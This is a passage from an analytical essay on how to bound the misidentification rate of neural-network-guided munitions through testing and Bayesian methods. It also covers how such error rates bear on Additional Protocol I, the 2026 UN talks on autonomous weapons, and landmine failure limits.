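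Checking only the common cells limits how low a bound the method can establish. Zhao and colleagues suggest examining enough of them to cover, say, 99% of the profile and, to be cautious, counting everything else as an error, so the bound can never fall below 1%. A bound of one in a million would require leaving no more than a millionth of the profile unexamined.

A more serious weakness for weapons is how the method scores empty cells, which contain no labelled data. It treats the network's most frequent answer in such a cell as correct, assuming that the network does better than guessing. If a paint scheme makes the network label every bus in an empty cell as military, that cell gets a perfect score. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is a strong one where a network performs very badly, and they suggest having people label such regions once there is a way to detect them.

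*CUBICS* (2026) follows the same logic with coarser divisions, estimating a separate failure probability for each type of situation. This avoids the rapid growth in the number of cells, but each type of situation needs enough test data of its own.

### A component that may be perfect

Proof can also reduce testing in a system with two channels, either of which can prevent the failure. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that multiplying the failure probabilities of two fallible channels is wrong. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case in which multiplying is legitimate.

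Littlewood and Rushby took their idea from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main channel has about 100,000 lines of software, far too many for anyone to claim that it is free of faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup channel is hard-wired and much simpler. An assessor might reasonably believe that it has no design faults and so will never fail because of one. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect".

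Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and *p*_B the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. The system fails only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. They can still multiply the two probabilities, because a hard demand makes a fallible channel more likely to fail but doesn't affect whether the simple channel is perfect.

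The assessor's beliefs about the two channels may still be linked, for instance through a shared sensor or a mistake in the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby cover this with an extra term *C*:

$$P(\text{failure on a demand}) \le C + p_A\,p_B$$

They consider one in 1,000 plausible for *p*_A, one in 100 for *p*_B, and one in 100,000 for *C*. The bound is then 2 in 100,000. Showing this by testing alone would take about 150,000 failure-free demands, while showing a *p*_A of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

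That bound averages over two possibilities. Leaving *C* aside, there is a 99% chance that the backup is perfect and the system never fails, and a 1% chance that the system fails as often as once in 1,000 demands. If a whole fleet carries the same backup, the same possibility applies to every weapon in it.

The bound also cannot fall below *C*. Even if *p*_A and *p*_B were both one in 10,000, giving a product of one in 100 million, the bound would stay just above one in 100,000. British assessors often cap claims for whole systems at a similar level because they think some doubt about shared causes always remains.

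On an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005, a design mistake disabled both the main fuel system and its backup. Two engines stopped because a faulty computer had not moved fuel into their tanks, although other tanks held plenty. A separate device measured the fuel and could raise an alarm, but the warning computer discarded its alarms unless both main fuel computers had failed. The designers had misjudged how to tell a healthy computer from a faulty one.

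Assessors who prefer not to assign a value to *C* can use a rule from Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the rule as multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. Someone who is 95% confident that *p*_A is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident of the same for *p*_B, can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million. This holds however the two beliefs are related, but 15% is a lot of doubt for a claim of such a low failure probability.

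### Adding tests to a prior belief

Conservative Bayesian inference combines an assessor's degree of belief that a component has no faults with failure-free tests of that component. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior, which specifies how likely each possible failure probability is. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that experts can supply one, because experts see few comparable products and seldom learn how often those fail. Their method needs only one number from the assessor, the probability *P* that the component has no faults, and then uses the prior consistent with *P* that gives the worst prediction.

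The worst prior turns out to put all the remaining probability on a single failure probability *q*. After *n* failure-free demands, the chance of failure on the next one is

$$\frac{(1-P)\,q\,(1-q)^n}{P+(1-P)(1-q)^n}$$

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the component never fails, and it then handles 10,000 demands without a failure.

| If faulty, the component fails once in | Chance that it would pass 10,000 demands | Chance of failure on the next demand |
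|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.005 in a million |
| 10,000 | 37% | 3.9 in a million |
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.9 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.1 in a million |

A component that failed often would almost certainly have failed during the test, and one that fails very rarely is unlikely to fail on the next demand. The worst failure probability lies in between, at about one in 9,600, and gives a 3.9 in a million chance of failure on the next demand. An assessor with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, would get 1 in 10,002 from the same test, about 25 times as high. To reduce the chance of failure to one in a million, the first assessor needs about 39,000 failure-free demands and the second about a million. An assessor only 50% sure that the component is perfect would need about 280,000.

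A more pessimistic prior doesn't always give a more cautious answer. If the assessor assumed that a faulty component fails on every demand, a single success would prove the component perfect. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim and a particular set of observations. They solve a more general problem, in which the assessor gives probabilities for several ranges of the failure probability and the test may include failures. Their solution also shows that the assessor doesn't have to believe in perfection. If the assessor is 90% sure that the component fails no more than once in ten million demands, rather than that it never fails, the result rises only from 3.9 to 4.0 in a million.

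The figure of 3.9 in a million applies to the next demand and is not a long-run rate. Over the next million demands, the worst-case chance of at least one failure is 9.5%, nearly all of the original 10% doubt. The method also assumes that demands are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect.

Researchers on driverless cars are extending the method. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme in which a few vehicles enter service first and the fleet grows as failure-free driving raises the conservative prediction. Other work it cites carries evidence over from one software version to the next if there are grounds to believe the change was an improvement. This could let a munition's developers keep some credit for earlier failure-free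 trials after retraining, instead of restarting the count at zero. They would need evidence of the improvement, however, and a retrained network can get worse on some inputs as it gets better on others.

Most of the gain still comes from the initial 90%, and there is little evidence for that number. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest supporting it with earlier products of the same process that proved fault-free, or with verification steps known to catch a high percentage of faults. Both arguments rely on past software whose perfection nobody could confirm. Littlewood and Rushby admit that there is no experience in assessing such probabilities. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed testing the theory experimentally, because critical software is supposed to show so few faults that nobody can tell from counting them whether a certification standard works.

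### Perception networks and simple monitors

Nobody could hold such a belief about the munition's own network, because it has known errors and, as Littlewood and Rushby say, a single failure in testing disproves a claim of perfection. Zhao and colleagues also find it hard to justify the prior knowledge that these Bayesian methods need when the software is a deep network. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) argues that a learned model alone cannot reach the required statistical guarantee, and recommends running a monitor beside it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the same arrangement as a way to limit how much of a system has to be highly trusted.

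The belief may be reasonable for a simple monitor, such as a short program that compares a target's position with a box the operator has drawn on a map and blocks any dive outside it. Engineers can specify exactly what the program should do, prove that the code does it, and run it on 10,000 recorded positions in an afternoon. Since the program can only block dives, blocking one by mistake could lead to a missed target but not a wrongful strike. The monitor must not share a position sensor with the rest of the munition, because a jammed satellite signal could then make both fail.

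On the road out of town, where one strike in ten hit a civilian vehicle, suppose the box contains every military vehicle but only 1% of the civilian ones. If the monitor works, the share of wrongful strikes falls to about 1 in 910. If there is a 1% chance that the monitor doesn't work at all, the average share is about 1 in 460, and half of the expected wrongful strikes come from the case where it doesn't work. More proof and testing of the monitor could remove that half. The other half are strikes on civilian vehicles inside the box, where the munition depends entirely on its network. A monitor that could tell a farmer's truck from a troop carrier would also have to learn from examples, so it would be no easier to believe that it was perfect than that the network was.

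## What failure probability does weapons law tolerate?

Weapons law sets no maximum failure probability, as Bruun and colleagues found. An error rate can still affect whether a weapon or attack is lawful, but its role differs between articles of the 1977 treaty Additional Protocol I.

| Provision | Who must comply, and when | What an error rate can show |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | The state, before it adopts a weapon | Whether normal use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances |
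| Article 51(4) | Whoever launches an attack | Whether the user can direct the weapon at a specific military objective in this place |
| Article 57 | Those who plan or decide on an attack, up to the strike | Whether a different weapon, road or hour would endanger fewer civilians |
| Article 50(1) | Whoever treats a person as a target | How much doubt remains that the person is a civilian |
| Article 52(3) | Whoever treats a normally civilian object as a target | How much doubt remains about its military use |

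### The weapon, the attack and the alternatives

Article 36 is the only one of the five that concerns the weapon apart from any particular attack. Because the question is whether use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", a reviewer doesn't have to approve or reject the weapon outright. In the earlier example, the munition misidentified one target in 901 on the supply road and one in 10 on the road out of town. A reviewer could approve it for the first road and forbid its use on the second. The ICRC expects rigorous reviews to produce restrictions of this kind. The reviewer therefore needs a separate failure probability for each kind of place where the army expects to use the munition, since an average would hide the differences.

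The ICRC also holds that a state must review a weapon again after a modification that alters its function or effects, including changes that result from machine learning. Retraining a network can therefore require a new legal review as well as a new count of failure-free trials. States disagree about how large the change must be. In September 2026, government experts met in Geneva to finish draft elements for an agreement on autonomous weapons. The automatic transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) show Britain and Mozambique asking to replace a "substantial" impact with a "material" one. Under either word, it is unclear whether a state must review a retrained network that still mislabels one civilian vehicle in 1,000 but now mislabels ambulances instead of tractors.

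Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Every weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing, so "cannot be directed" must allow some error, though the Article doesn't specify how much. The ICRC's examples depend mostly on what the user knows. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy vehicles could trigger it.

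If that is right, testing can affect the legality of an attack without changing the weapon. Suppose two munitions each misidentify one target in 100,000. The first manufacturer fired its munition 30 times without a misidentification, which supports an upper bound of 9.5% on the misidentification rate. The second ran 30,000 realistic engagements, also without a misidentification, which supports a bound of one in 10,000. The munitions are equally dangerous to civilians, but a commander has far better grounds for trusting the second, and could lawfully launch it in some places where launching the first would be reckless.

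Article 57 requires feasible precautions, so compliance depends on the alternatives a unit has. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. In the previous section, drawing a box on a map cut the share of wrongful strikes on the road out of town from one in 10 to about one in 910. If a unit has the monitor and the time to draw the box, Article 57 would require it to do so, whatever error rate the other rules might allow.

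The error rate a commander may accept can therefore fall as equipment improves. A munition that is the best available this year may be the wrong choice next year, if the unit by then also has one that sends the operator a picture before it dives. The ICRC adds that a technical safeguard does not fulfil the duty by itself. Someone still has to find out, as close to the launch as possible, whether the town's residents are leaving by that road today.

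### How much doubt is too much?

Article 50(1) requires an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian to presume that the person is one. Article 52(3) extends the presumption to objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a farmer's truck, when the attacker is in doubt about whether the enemy is using them for military action. These rules come closest to governing a single strike, and doubt about a single vehicle can be expressed as a probability.

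A soldier who thought a truck had a one-in-ten chance of belonging to a farmer, as on the road out of town, would be in doubt in any ordinary sense of the word. It is much less clear whether a one-in-900 chance, as on the supply road, amounts to doubt, and the Protocol doesn't settle the question. The ICRC's test is whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack under the conditions of the moment, and it regards this test as particularly demanding for objects normally in civilian use.

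Doubt about individual vehicles adds up to the long-run error rate. If the munition attacks *n* vehicles, and vehicle *i* is a valid target with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected share of misidentifications is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If the probabilities are right, an army that forbade any attack with *p*ᵢ below 99% would thus misidentify the target in at most one attack in 100 on average. The shield described earlier, which blocks a dive when the probability may be below 60%, could allow up to 40 in 100. For the rate to fall to one in a million on the road out of town, a network that recognises 90% of military vehicles would have to mislabel no more than one civilian vehicle in 110 million.

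The ICRC objects to expressing such judgements as numbers. It argues that a person's status depends on context, conduct and intent, which nobody can reduce to values in a target profile. This is a strong objection to using the munition to determine who is a civilian, but a weaker one to measuring the munition's error rate, because qualified people make the legal judgement when they label the test cases.

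### One attack or ten?

If a unit launches ten munitions on the road out of town, they will on average destroy nine troop carriers and one civilian vehicle. Whether a commander may weigh the troop carriers against the civilian vehicle depends on what counts as an attack. The law prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If the whole launch is one attack, a commander might call the loss of the civilian vehicle incidental harm and argue that destroying nine troop carriers outweighs it. If each dive is a separate attack, the one that hits the civilian vehicle brings no military advantage to weigh against the harm.

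The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on what counts as an attack. It counts a separate attack each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages something, and considers that attack to begin when a person activates the weapon. But it allows a commander to judge the advantage of several strikes in light of a larger operation if that operation is finite and the strikes serve a common objective, such as destroying an air-defence system radar by radar.

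The ICRC's position seems better for misidentifications. Incidental harm accompanies an attack on a military objective, such as injuries to people standing near a tank. In the example, the munition targets the civilian vehicle itself. Counting that strike as incidental would allow a commander to plan for a certain number of strikes on civilians as long as the other strikes succeeded.

But judging each strike separately still requires a limit on errors, because nobody knows before launch which of the ten strikes will go wrong. The commander knows only that each has about a 90% chance of hitting a valid target, and the law does not specify whether that is enough.

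### Malfunctions and foreseeable errors

These rules concern what people decide on the information reasonably available to them, so a strike on civilians is not in itself a violation. If a well-tested munition falls on a bus because a wire broke, nobody has directed an attack at the bus, and the commander may have taken every feasible precaution.

A known error rate changes this, because a commander who knows that about one in ten munitions will strike wrongly on the road out of town can expect about one wrongful strike from launching ten there. The ICRC says users must consider the risk of error and malfunction, along with tampering and enemy deception, before they activate an autonomous weapon.

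The Patriot missile system's misclassification error was foreseeable, because testers had found the problem years before it killed anyone. Patriot shot down military aircraft from its own side, so the rules that protect civilians did not apply. If the aircraft had been airliners, the US Army could hardly have called the error unforeseeable.

An army has an incentive not to test a weapon, because without tests it never learns the weapon's error rate. But the law requires planners to do everything feasible to obtain the information they need to assess an attack's likely consequences, so they cannot rely on ignorance they could have avoided. The ICRC also reads Article 51(4) to mean that launching a weapon without knowing what might trigger it is itself indiscriminate.

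Whether an error is foreseeable also depends on the number of engagements. If a weapon misidentifies its target once per million engagements, a commander who launches a single munition can reasonably expect no error. A state that expects three million engagements over the weapon's service life has a 95% chance of at least one. If near-certainty of a wrongful strike during a fleet's lifetime made a weapon unlawful, every widely used weapon would be unlawful, including the rifle. The expected number of errors is more useful as a reason for the reviewer to ask what causes them and whether a feasible change would prevent them than as a test of lawfulness.

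### Does the ICRC ask for proof?

The ICRC's standard is the most demanding of the main positions. In a paper first published in October 2025, it argues that because the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the exact target, place or time of a strike, they must ensure before activation that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law. This requirement covers the whole area and period in which the weapon is active.

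The ICRC's wording has the same form as a property in formal verification, because it requires the strike to be lawful in every situation in a given set. No number of tests can establish such a claim. For the munition, a proof cannot establish it either, because nobody can write "lawful target" as a condition on pixels. If the ICRC meant its wording literally, the requirement would rule out any autonomous weapon that might ever meet a civilian.

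Much of the ICRC's paper, however, is worded in terms of likelihood. Users have to account for changes that are "reasonably foreseeable". They should attack only types of target whose legal status will probably stay the same until the strike. The treaty the ICRC wants would require a user to be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate. The ICRC prefers military submarines to repurposed lorries as targets partly because a merchant ship is less likely to trigger a weapon designed for submarines. Good evidence of a low enough failure probability could satisfy a reasonable person on all these points, so the ICRC does not seem to require mathematical proof.

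The ICRC wants to narrow the conditions in which autonomous weapons may be used. It would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and would allow these weapons only where no civilians are present. Armed forces already do much of this. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians and with an operator watching.

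Such limits can reduce the error rate more than years of work on the network. Suppose an army closes a road to ordinary traffic, so that only one vehicle in 1,000 on it is civilian. About one engagement in 900,000 would then be a misidentification with the same network, compared with one in 10 on the road out of town.

The army also needs far fewer observations to support this figure. If observers check 3,000 independently chosen vehicles on the closed road and find no civilian ones, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 vehicles there is civilian. If testers show the network images of 3,000 different civilian vehicles and it makes no mistakes, they can say with the same confidence that its error rate on such vehicles is below one in 1,000. Together, the two bounds limit misidentifications to about 1.1 per million engagements, with at least 90% confidence. The 6,000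 observations replace about 3.0 million test engagements, although the army still has to check that the network recognises enough military vehicles.

The weak point is that the test images must resemble the civilian vehicles that end up on a closed road. Those may be ambulances, or overloaded lorries whose drivers are fleeing at night without lights, and the network may do much worse on them than on ordinary traffic. The vehicle count also goes out of date as soon as the front moves.

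The ICRC's argument about swarms, groups of weapons that coordinate with one another, is less convincing. The ICRC points out that users can know how a complex swarm will perform only through probability distributions tied to the inputs they expect. It doubts that a commander could anticipate a swarm's effects on that basis, and concludes that such systems would likely be indiscriminate by nature. But a probability distribution over expected inputs is an operational profile, and any weapon's tested failure rate depends on one. Artillery officers also rely on probability distributions to predict where shells will land. If relying on probability distributions disqualified a weapon, very few weapons would pass a legal review.

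The argument is stronger if it is limited to use near civilians. When 50 munitions react to one another, testing them one at a time will not reveal errors that arise only in the group, so each trial must release all 50. To show that fewer than one release in 1,000 goes wrong, testers need about 3,000 failure-free releases, or 150,000 individual flights. Without such evidence, a commander cannot responsibly launch the swarm near civilians. But the same swarm might be usable against warships far from any civilian shipping, and "indiscriminate by nature" is too broad a label for a weapon that a state intends to use only there.

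### As good as a soldier?

Another approach compares the weapon with soldiers, so a munition might seem acceptable if it mistakes civilians for enemies no more often than they do. Some governments go further and expect autonomous weapons to reduce harm. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia claimed, without giving figures, that such weapons had big advantages for compliance with humanitarian law.

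The comparison requires knowing how often people misidentify targets, and records of civilian deaths don't provide this. If investigators traced half the civilian deaths in a campaign to mistaken identity, soldiers might have misidentified one target in 20 or one in 20,000, depending on how many targets they attacked. Kalra and Paddock could compare driverless cars with human drivers because they had figures for both deaths and miles. To calculate a similar rate for soldiers, someone would have to count all the engagements and find out what each one hit.

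An army could instead test its soldiers on the same traffic as the munition. Their results would depend on the conditions as much as the rifle's do in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*. A guard at a checkpoint can walk round a truck and talk to the driver, while a pilot may see it for only a few seconds. If soldiers made three misidentifications in 300 trials, their estimated error rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the munition's standard would be uncertain by a factor of 14.

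Showing that the munition's misidentification rate is below 1% takes only 299 engagements without an error, which a large test programme could run. But as with stricter limits, even a munition with half the permitted rate would usually fail the test.

Even if good figures showed that the munition misidentifies targets no more often than soldiers do, that would not make it lawful. Suppose an operator alone and the munition alone each misidentify one target in 100, but an operator who sees the munition's choice before the dive catches nine in ten of its mistakes. The munition could attack by itself if it only had to match soldiers, but Article 57 would require the operator's confirmation wherever feasible, because it reduces misidentifications to one in 1,000.

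The same reasoning can favour using the munition. If it misidentifies fewer targets than any available pilot and causes no more harm in other ways, a commander who must minimise civilian harm has a strong reason to use it. The ICRC emphasises the opposite case, in which a person could intervene and prevent the harm. Which case applies depends on error rates, so an army that has never measured its pilots' error rates cannot tell.

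Soldiers and autonomous weapons with the same error rate can also cause different amounts of harm. One soldier may recognise an aid lorry that another mistakes for a rocket launcher, but copies of the same neural network make the same mistakes. And if the munition is so cheap that an army carries out ten times as many attacks, the same error rate produces ten times as many wrongful strikes.

### Weighing the risk

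In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues look for a way to set thresholds. They start from the ICRC's proposal to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and object that predictability is a matter of degree. No real weapon is entirely predictable, so a regulator who wants such a ban has to decide how much predictability is enough.

They adapt a method that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses to describe climate risks, which breaks a risk into four parts. Applied to the munition, these are roughly as follows:

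- The hazard is the network's tendency to mislabel vehicles, together with the size of the warhead and the length of the flight.
- The exposure is the traffic on the road and anyone living beside it.
- The vulnerability is whatever makes those people easier to harm, such as having no warning or no means of leaving.
- The response is what reduces the risk, such as a boundary on the map or a way to switch the munition off.

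A failure probability does not measure how much harm each failure causes. A munition that misidentifies one target in 1,000 and kills one person each time causes, on average, one wrongful death per 1,000 engagements. A munition that misidentifies one target in 5,000 but kills ten people each time causes two, although its failure probability is five times lower. A limit on the misidentification rate alone could therefore allow the second munition and prohibit the first.

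Blanchard and colleagues also want regulators to consider how well founded an estimate is, based on the data, the assumptions and the agreement among experts. This test is broader than a confidence level. Under it, regulators would have less trust in a figure such as the one-in-a-million chance of mislabelling a bus twice, because that figure assumed the two looks were independent.

The threshold ultimately depends on "risk appetite", the amount of risk that an organisation or person will accept in pursuit of an objective. Blanchard and colleagues propose that a forum of many interested parties decide this, but they acknowledge that it is hard to say who belongs to the relevant community when the regulation is international. The problem is worse for weapons than for most technologies, because the army that launches the munition gets the benefit while the people driving out of town bear the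 risk and have no say.

A threshold agreed in this way could not replace the existing rules. An army whose munition had a failure probability well below it would still have to take further feasible precautions under Article 57. Blanchard and colleagues cite for comparison the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which is closer to that Article. The principle divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. States could similarly use a numerical threshold to reject the worst weapons without implying that every weapon below it is good enough.

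### What states agreed in 2026

The Geneva experts worked from a draft called the rolling text. The 18 December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes these weapons much as the ICRC does, although the experts had agreed on its wording only provisionally. By their last week of talks in September 2026, the draft also included a prohibition on using such weapons if nobody can anticipate their effects, and requirements on testing, predictability and reliability.

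Delegates could not agree on how reliable a weapon should be. Singapore said that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard the text required. Australia, France, Japan and Singapore wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently". Australia said a weapon should be predictable enough to inform human judgement and to keep its effects within the law. Ukraine thought the requirement was common sense, because any responsible user or commander would want a reliable weapon.

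"Adequately" doesn't set a limit, but under Australia's explanation, a weapon is adequately reliable if its users can meet their legal duties, so the standard depends on the five Articles. A joint statement by Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security says that the treaties contain no separate rule on predictability, but that nobody can take precautions or judge proportionality without being able to foresee an attack's effects.

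The argument over testing may matter more for statistical evidence. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted the text to call for realistic simulations, while Britain wanted to require simulations only when necessary. The joint statement warned that deleting the word "variable" before "environments" would allow tests in a narrow range of settings unlike those of actual use, and proposed "representative and anticipated operational environments" as an alternative. Without such wording, a state could test the munition only on the supply road and truthfully report the munition as tested.

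The day before the experts adopted their report, the draft used the phrase "adequately reliable" manner. According to the United Nations transcript of that day's meeting, Nottingham University's representative objected that the expected standard was unclear and proposed defining reliability as the probability that the weapon functions correctly and has the effects its users anticipate. That definition would have brought the legal term close to the engineering one, but it would not have specified which occasions to count, under what conditions, or what probability is acceptable. States have, however, put numbers into treaties on other weapons.

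The same draft no longer required weapons to be explainable, which Chile and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots regretted. The ICRC had argued that using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain is like firing blind. Testers can measure how often a network misidentifies targets without being able to explain any of its mistakes. A long series of good tests can therefore support a claim that a weapon is reliable, and predictable over many uses, but not that it is explainable. Dropping the requirement makes it easier to defend a weapon on statistics alone.

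The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair later told the preparatory meeting that the report includes measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. These measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

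The report is not a treaty. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye said shortly before the adoption that the elements create no new legal obligations. It would read "must" as binding each state only to the extent of that state's existing duties. Türkiye, like the United States, is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on this reading the report does not oblige it to conduct reviews under Article 36 or to apply the Protocol's presumptions in cases of doubt.

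The two-year mandate that followed in November uses the word "develop" for work on an instrument because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries had wanted a binding agreement, which the United States and Russia opposed. The ICRC regretted the outcome and, as A News reported, noted that 163 states had called at the United Nations the month before for negotiations on an instrument.

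## Which numerical limits have treaties, courts and armed forces set?

States wrote failure rates into the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), which restricts mines, booby-traps and similar devices on land. The protocol is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which the Geneva experts also met. A mine is a fair comparison for the munition because it too attacks without anyone confirming the target.

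### The limits on landmines

The strictest figures apply to anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. Each mine must have a device that blows it up after a time. It must also have a back-up that makes it inoperable when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. The Protocol's Technical Annex sets two limits:

- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
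- With both devices counted together, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may therefore remain after a month and up to ten may still work after four months.

Neither limit concerns whom the mine kills. A mine that kills a farmer on the third day has not failed under the Annex, because it was supposed to be working then. The limits control how long the danger lasts, and a rough calculation shows by how much. In the worst permitted case, every mine works for 30 days, a tenth of them work until day 120, and one in 1,000 works indefinitely. Over ten years, the average number of days for which a mine is dangerous is

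$$30 + 0.1\times 90 + 0.001\times 3{,}530 \approx 42.5$$

A mine that never stops working would be dangerous for 3,650 days, about 86 times as long as the 42.5 days under the limits. The limits therefore greatly reduce the danger to civilians, but 30 of the 42.5 days fall in the first month, before either limit applies.

### How someone would test a mine

The Annex requires states to design and construct mines to meet these limits, but doesn't specify how many mines to test, in what climate, or with what confidence. If 29 tested mines all self-destruct on time, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that fewer than 10% fail. To show the second limit is met at the same confidence, testers would need 2,995 mines, with none still working after 120 days. They could lay them all on the same day and finish the test in four months.

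Testers can also allow some failures. If no more than four of 100 mines fail to self-destruct, they can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. A design with a true failure rate of 5% would pass this test only 44% of the time, while one with a rate of 2% would pass 95% of the time.

Testers could check the second limit with fewer mines. If a tenth of the mines fail to self-destruct, the one-in-1,000 limit allows only 1% of that tenth to remain working. Testers could disable the self-destruct device on 299 mines and check that the back-up stops every one. Together with the 29 mines for the first limit, that makes 328 mines instead of 2,995, with at least 90% confidence in the combined result. This assumes that the back-up works as reliably when the self-destruct device fails on its own as when testers disable it.

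But this assumes that the back-up works equally well in mines whose first device has failed by itself. Cold ground might both stop the timer and make the battery last longer, so the two failures would occur together and the true rate would be higher. The dependence can also help, because a flat battery that stops a mine from self-destructing may also stop it from working as a mine. A test of 2,995 complete mines covers both possibilities, at least for the ground in which the testers lay them.

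Enforcement is weak. Parties must report each year on matters including the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements, and they must consult one another about problems. A state could also declare that, for mines it had already produced, it would defer compliance for up to nine years from the Protocol's entry into force. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, records that Belarus made such a declaration in 2004. During the deferral, a state could use scattered mines that met either the self-destruction or the self-deactivation requirement, but it had to minimise its use of mines that did not meet the requirements.

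### Where the mines treaty has no numbers

The same Protocol limits the percentage of mines that may outlive their timers, but its rules about targets contain no percentages. It prohibits placing a mine that is not on, or directed against, a military objective, and delivering mines by a method that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. It also repeats the presumption that a house or a school is not in military use if there is doubt, but does not specify how much doubt is too much.

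The Protocol is also less strict about mines that attack vehicles. When the U.S. Senate considered the original Convention, it recorded the President's intention to seek self-destruct devices on all remotely delivered mines. The final text requires remotely delivered mines other than anti-personnel ones to have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible". They must stop working when they no longer serve their military purpose, but the Protocol sets no failure rate or number of days. These mines are the most like the munition, which also attacks vehicles.

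When soldiers lay anti-personnel mines by hand, their army may use mines that meet the two limits. Otherwise, it must mark the area, have military personnel monitor it, keep civilians out by fencing or other means, and clear the mines before leaving. If another state's forces take over the area, they can accept these duties instead. An army may leave mines that throw fragments in a horizontal arc of less than 90 degrees unfenced for up to 72 hours if they are right beside the unit that laid them and soldiers monitor the area to keep civilians out.

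This choice makes sense because both options reduce the risk to civilians. The timer limits how long they could encounter a working mine, and the fence makes an encounter unlikely. Closing a road to civilian traffic before launching the munition works like the fence. But the Protocol requires the "effective exclusion" of civilians without saying how many may get through, so an army that chooses the fence does not have to demonstrate a failure rate.

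The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which covers weapons that scatter many small bombs, relies on design features instead of a maximum failure rate. Some of the bombs may fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. Design features are easier to enforce because an inspector can open one weapon and see whether they are there. Checking a failure rate takes hundreds or thousands of firings, and the result depends on the ground, the weather and the age of the stock, all of which a state can choose if it runs its own tests. However, a weapon can have every required feature and still fail often.

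Under a similar requirement in the mines protocol, anti-personnel mines produced after 1 January 1997 must give a metal detector a signal at least as strong as that from 8 grams of iron. An inspector can check this on a single mine with ordinary equipment.

Nobody has set an equivalent limit for misidentification. An inspector can confirm that a munition contains a camera, a neural network and an abort switch, but can't tell from these parts whether the network will mistake a farmer's truck for a troop carrier.

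### What a court can measure after a strike

A court has to work out what caused a strike that has already happened. In June 2026, NDTV carried a Bloomberg report that mentions a Pentagon investigation into a strike in the Iranian city of Minab. The strike hit an elementary school beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and killed an estimated 120 children. When a weapon hits a school next to a base, the place where it landed may not show whether it missed the base, someone chose the wrong building, or someone chose the school on purpose.

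A numerical rule for such cases could be a distance. Suppose a court presumed that any shell landing within 100 metres of a military objective was aimed at that objective, and that any other shell was not. If the shells scatter around their aim point in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each direction, the chance that a shell lands more than *R* metres away is

$$P = e^{-R^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

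About one properly aimed shell in 3,000 would land outside the 100 metres if σ were 25 metres, compared with 61% if σ were 100 metres. Under the same rule, nearly every shell from an accurate gun would pass and most shells from an inaccurate one would fail, even if both crews aimed at the same barracks. A fairer rule would use the particular weapon's scatter at the range from which it fired.

No version of the distance rule would reveal a misidentification. If the munition mistakes a civilian truck for a military vehicle and hits it 30 metres from a tank, it has still landed well within the limit. To find the error, the court needs the munition's records of what the network classified as military.

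Tested failure rates could also mislead a court if it assumes that errors are independent. Suppose a manufacturer has shown that its munition misidentifies one target in 10,000, and a unit launches four of them, two of which destroy civilian buses. If errors were independent, the chance of exactly two in four would be about one in 17 million. A prosecutor might argue that this rules out an accident, so the commander must have meant to hit the buses. But all four munitions use the same network, and if both buses had the same misleading paint scheme, two errors would be almost as likely as one. The court would have to weigh the prosecutor's explanation against a shared fault as well as against bad luck.

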